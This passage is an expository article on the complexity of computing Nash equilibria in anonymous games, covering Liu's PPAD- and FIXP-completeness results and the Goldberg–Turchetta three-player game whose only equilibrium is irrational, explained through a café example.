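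The equations come from a polymatrix game with two strategies, going and staying. A player should choose whichever she strictly prefers. A chain of cube roots approximates this abrupt rule. Taking the cube root of 0.01 four times gives about 0.94, and starting from −0.01 gives about −0.94, so even a slight preference leads to a nearly pure strategy. If the preference is much weaker, the result may stay far from 1 and −1, but the player then loses little by mixing.

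A polynomial can take very large values at histograms that almost never occur, and these values would force all payoffs to shrink further. Liu therefore multiplies the table by a factor that falls exponentially as the number of opponents choosing A or B rises, and adjusts the polynomial to compensate. Another problem is that the main players can shift the average counts by changing their strategies. A pool of auxiliary players, whose payoffs follow the pattern of rock-paper-scissors, shifts the averages back almost exactly.

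The proof also has to show that every main player uses all three of her strategies often enough, because a near-equilibrium reveals little about the payoff of a rarely used strategy.

The constants are enormous, as in many results of this kind. Even a system of two cubic equations becomes a game whose number of players has more than a million digits. The theorem therefore describes how the running time grows as games become very large, and leaves open how hard it is to solve a game with a hundred or a million players.

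### Two strategies

Liu proves that two strategies are enough for PPAD-completeness at error 2^(−nᶜ), for every fixed rational c > 0, even though the reference points cannot form a grid. They lie on a line because a player with two strategies has only one free probability.

In the games used in the proof, one strategy always gives a payoff of 1/2. For all but at most two players, the other strategy's payoff is constant except at five or fewer values of the number of opponents who choose it. A few lines can therefore describe a player's incentives, however many opponents she has.

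A single probability cannot encode both a label and a freely chosen value, so Liu stores each variable in two players. A player's odds of going are the probability of going divided by the probability of staying. One player's odds are x times a tiny reference number, and the other's are (1 − x) times the same number. To find the probability that exactly r opponents go, we multiply the odds within each group of r opponents, add up these products, and multiply the total by the probability that no opponent goes. If the reference numbers are far enough apart, the product of the r largest odds dominates the sum. Liu can therefore use payoffs that depend on a particular count to measure this product.

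These products accumulate. If x is 0.3, the pair contributes a factor of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to every later product, apart from the known reference numbers. Another variable would contribute a different factor, so later measurements would mix up all the earlier values. The construction therefore includes a factor of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, in the next reference player's odds, to cancel the unknown factor before the next variable is measured.

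The construction uses 4q + 3 players for q variables. Ten variables need 43 players, but the smallest reference odds are then about 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁴. An error of 1/43 would hide incentives this small, so the proof works only for extremely small errors. Liu leaves open whether the lower bound at error 1/n also holds for two strategies.

### An anonymous game with no rational equilibrium

Some three-player games have only irrational equilibria. If each player has two strategies, such a game can be turned into an anonymous game with six strategies by having each player announce an identity along with a strategy. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou asked whether an anonymous game with only two strategies can lack a rational equilibrium.

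Goldberg and Turchetta answered this with a game for three players. In terms of the café, its payoffs are as follows.

| Choice | No other goes | One other goes | Both others go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ann stays | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben goes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben stays | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Cleo goes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo stays | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that Ann, Ben and Cleo go. If all three randomize in equilibrium, each must be indifferent between going and staying, which gives three equations.

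| Player | Condition for indifference |
|---|---|
| Ann | (b + c)/2 = (1 − b)(1 − c) |
| Ben | (1 − a)(1 − c) = (a + c)/4 |
| Cleo | ab = 1 − (a + b)/2 |

Eliminating b and c leaves 6a² + 7a − 8 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is a = (√241 − 7)/12, or about 0.71. Ben then goes with probability (√241 − 7)/16, about 0.53, and Cleo with probability (23 − √241)/36, about 0.21.

Goldberg and Turchetta also check that no equilibrium has a player using a pure strategy, so the equilibrium with √241 is the only one. If Cleo always stays at home, for example, Ann and Ben can be in equilibrium with each other only if Ann goes with probability 4/5 and Ben with probability 2/3. Going would then be worth 8/15 to Cleo and staying only 4/15, so she would not stay at home.

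### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP to describe how hard it is to find exact solutions that may be irrational. Each problem in FIXP is to find an exact fixed point of a continuous function that a short sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, minimums and maximums can compute. For example, the function 1/(1 + x) has one fixed point between 0 and 1, at (√5 − 1)/2. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a general game with three or more players is FIXP-complete.

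Liu proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete even for anonymous games with three strategies. The translation from fixed points to games must make the solution easy to recover, since the solution may be irrational and have no finite decimal expansion. In Liu's games, each unknown is a fixed multiple of one player's probability, and the equilibria correspond one-to-one with the solutions of the original problem.

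The proof again uses labels, but this time the equilibrium conditions force them to be exact. Suppose Ann and Ben can each go to the café, go to the cinema or stay at home. Ann goes out with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 3/5, and these probabilities are their labels. For each of them, the share of outings spent at the cinema stores a variable. Cleo sees how many of them go out and how many are at the cinema, and the following payoffs let us recover Ann's share.

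| Ann and Ben's choices | Cleo's payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody is at the cinema | 0 |
| One is at the cinema, the other at home | 1 |
| One is at the cinema, the other at the café | −1/2 |
| Both are at the cinema | −1 |

If Ann's share is θ, Cleo's expected payoff is θ/15, whatever Ben's share is. For instance, when Ben is at the cinema, he raises Cleo's payoff if Ann is at home but lowers it if she is out. Ann is out twice as often as she is at home, so the two effects cancel. With a different weight in place of −1/2, Cleo's payoff would depend on Ben's share instead of Ann's. If two players have the same label, a similar table gives the product of their shares, and Liu uses this to multiply.

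If Ann went out slightly more or less than 2/3 of the time, Ben's share would not cancel completely. The proof therefore first shows that each main player must use both "stay at home" and at least one other suitable strategy. Each player's indifference between these strategies, together with the response of a pool of auxiliary players, then determines her label exactly.

An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching strategies, can still be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose that one strategy always gives a payoff of 0.501 and another always gives 0.5. If everyone chooses the worse strategy, nobody can gain more than 0.001 by switching, but in the only exact equilibrium everyone chooses the better one. Finding a profile within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete, again with three strategies, if the distance is part of the input.

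### Results by accuracy and number of strategies

The table combines these hardness results with the earlier algorithms. "ETH" stands for the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, and a and c are fixed positive numbers.

| Required accuracy | Two strategies | Three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed error ε | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Error n⁻ᵃ with a < 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
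| Error 1/n | Quasi-polynomial time; Liu leaves open whether the three-strategy lower bound extends | Quasi-polynomial time, but at least n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) under ETH |
| Error n⁻ᵃ with a > 1 | Quasi-polynomial time; a polynomial-time algorithm would give an FPTAS | Quasi-polynomial time, with the same lower bound as for 1/n |
| Error 2^(−nᶜ) | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Small distance to an exact equilibrium | In FIXPₐ | FIXPₐ-complete |
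| Exact equilibrium | In FIXP; sometimes only irrational equilibria exist | FIXP-complete |
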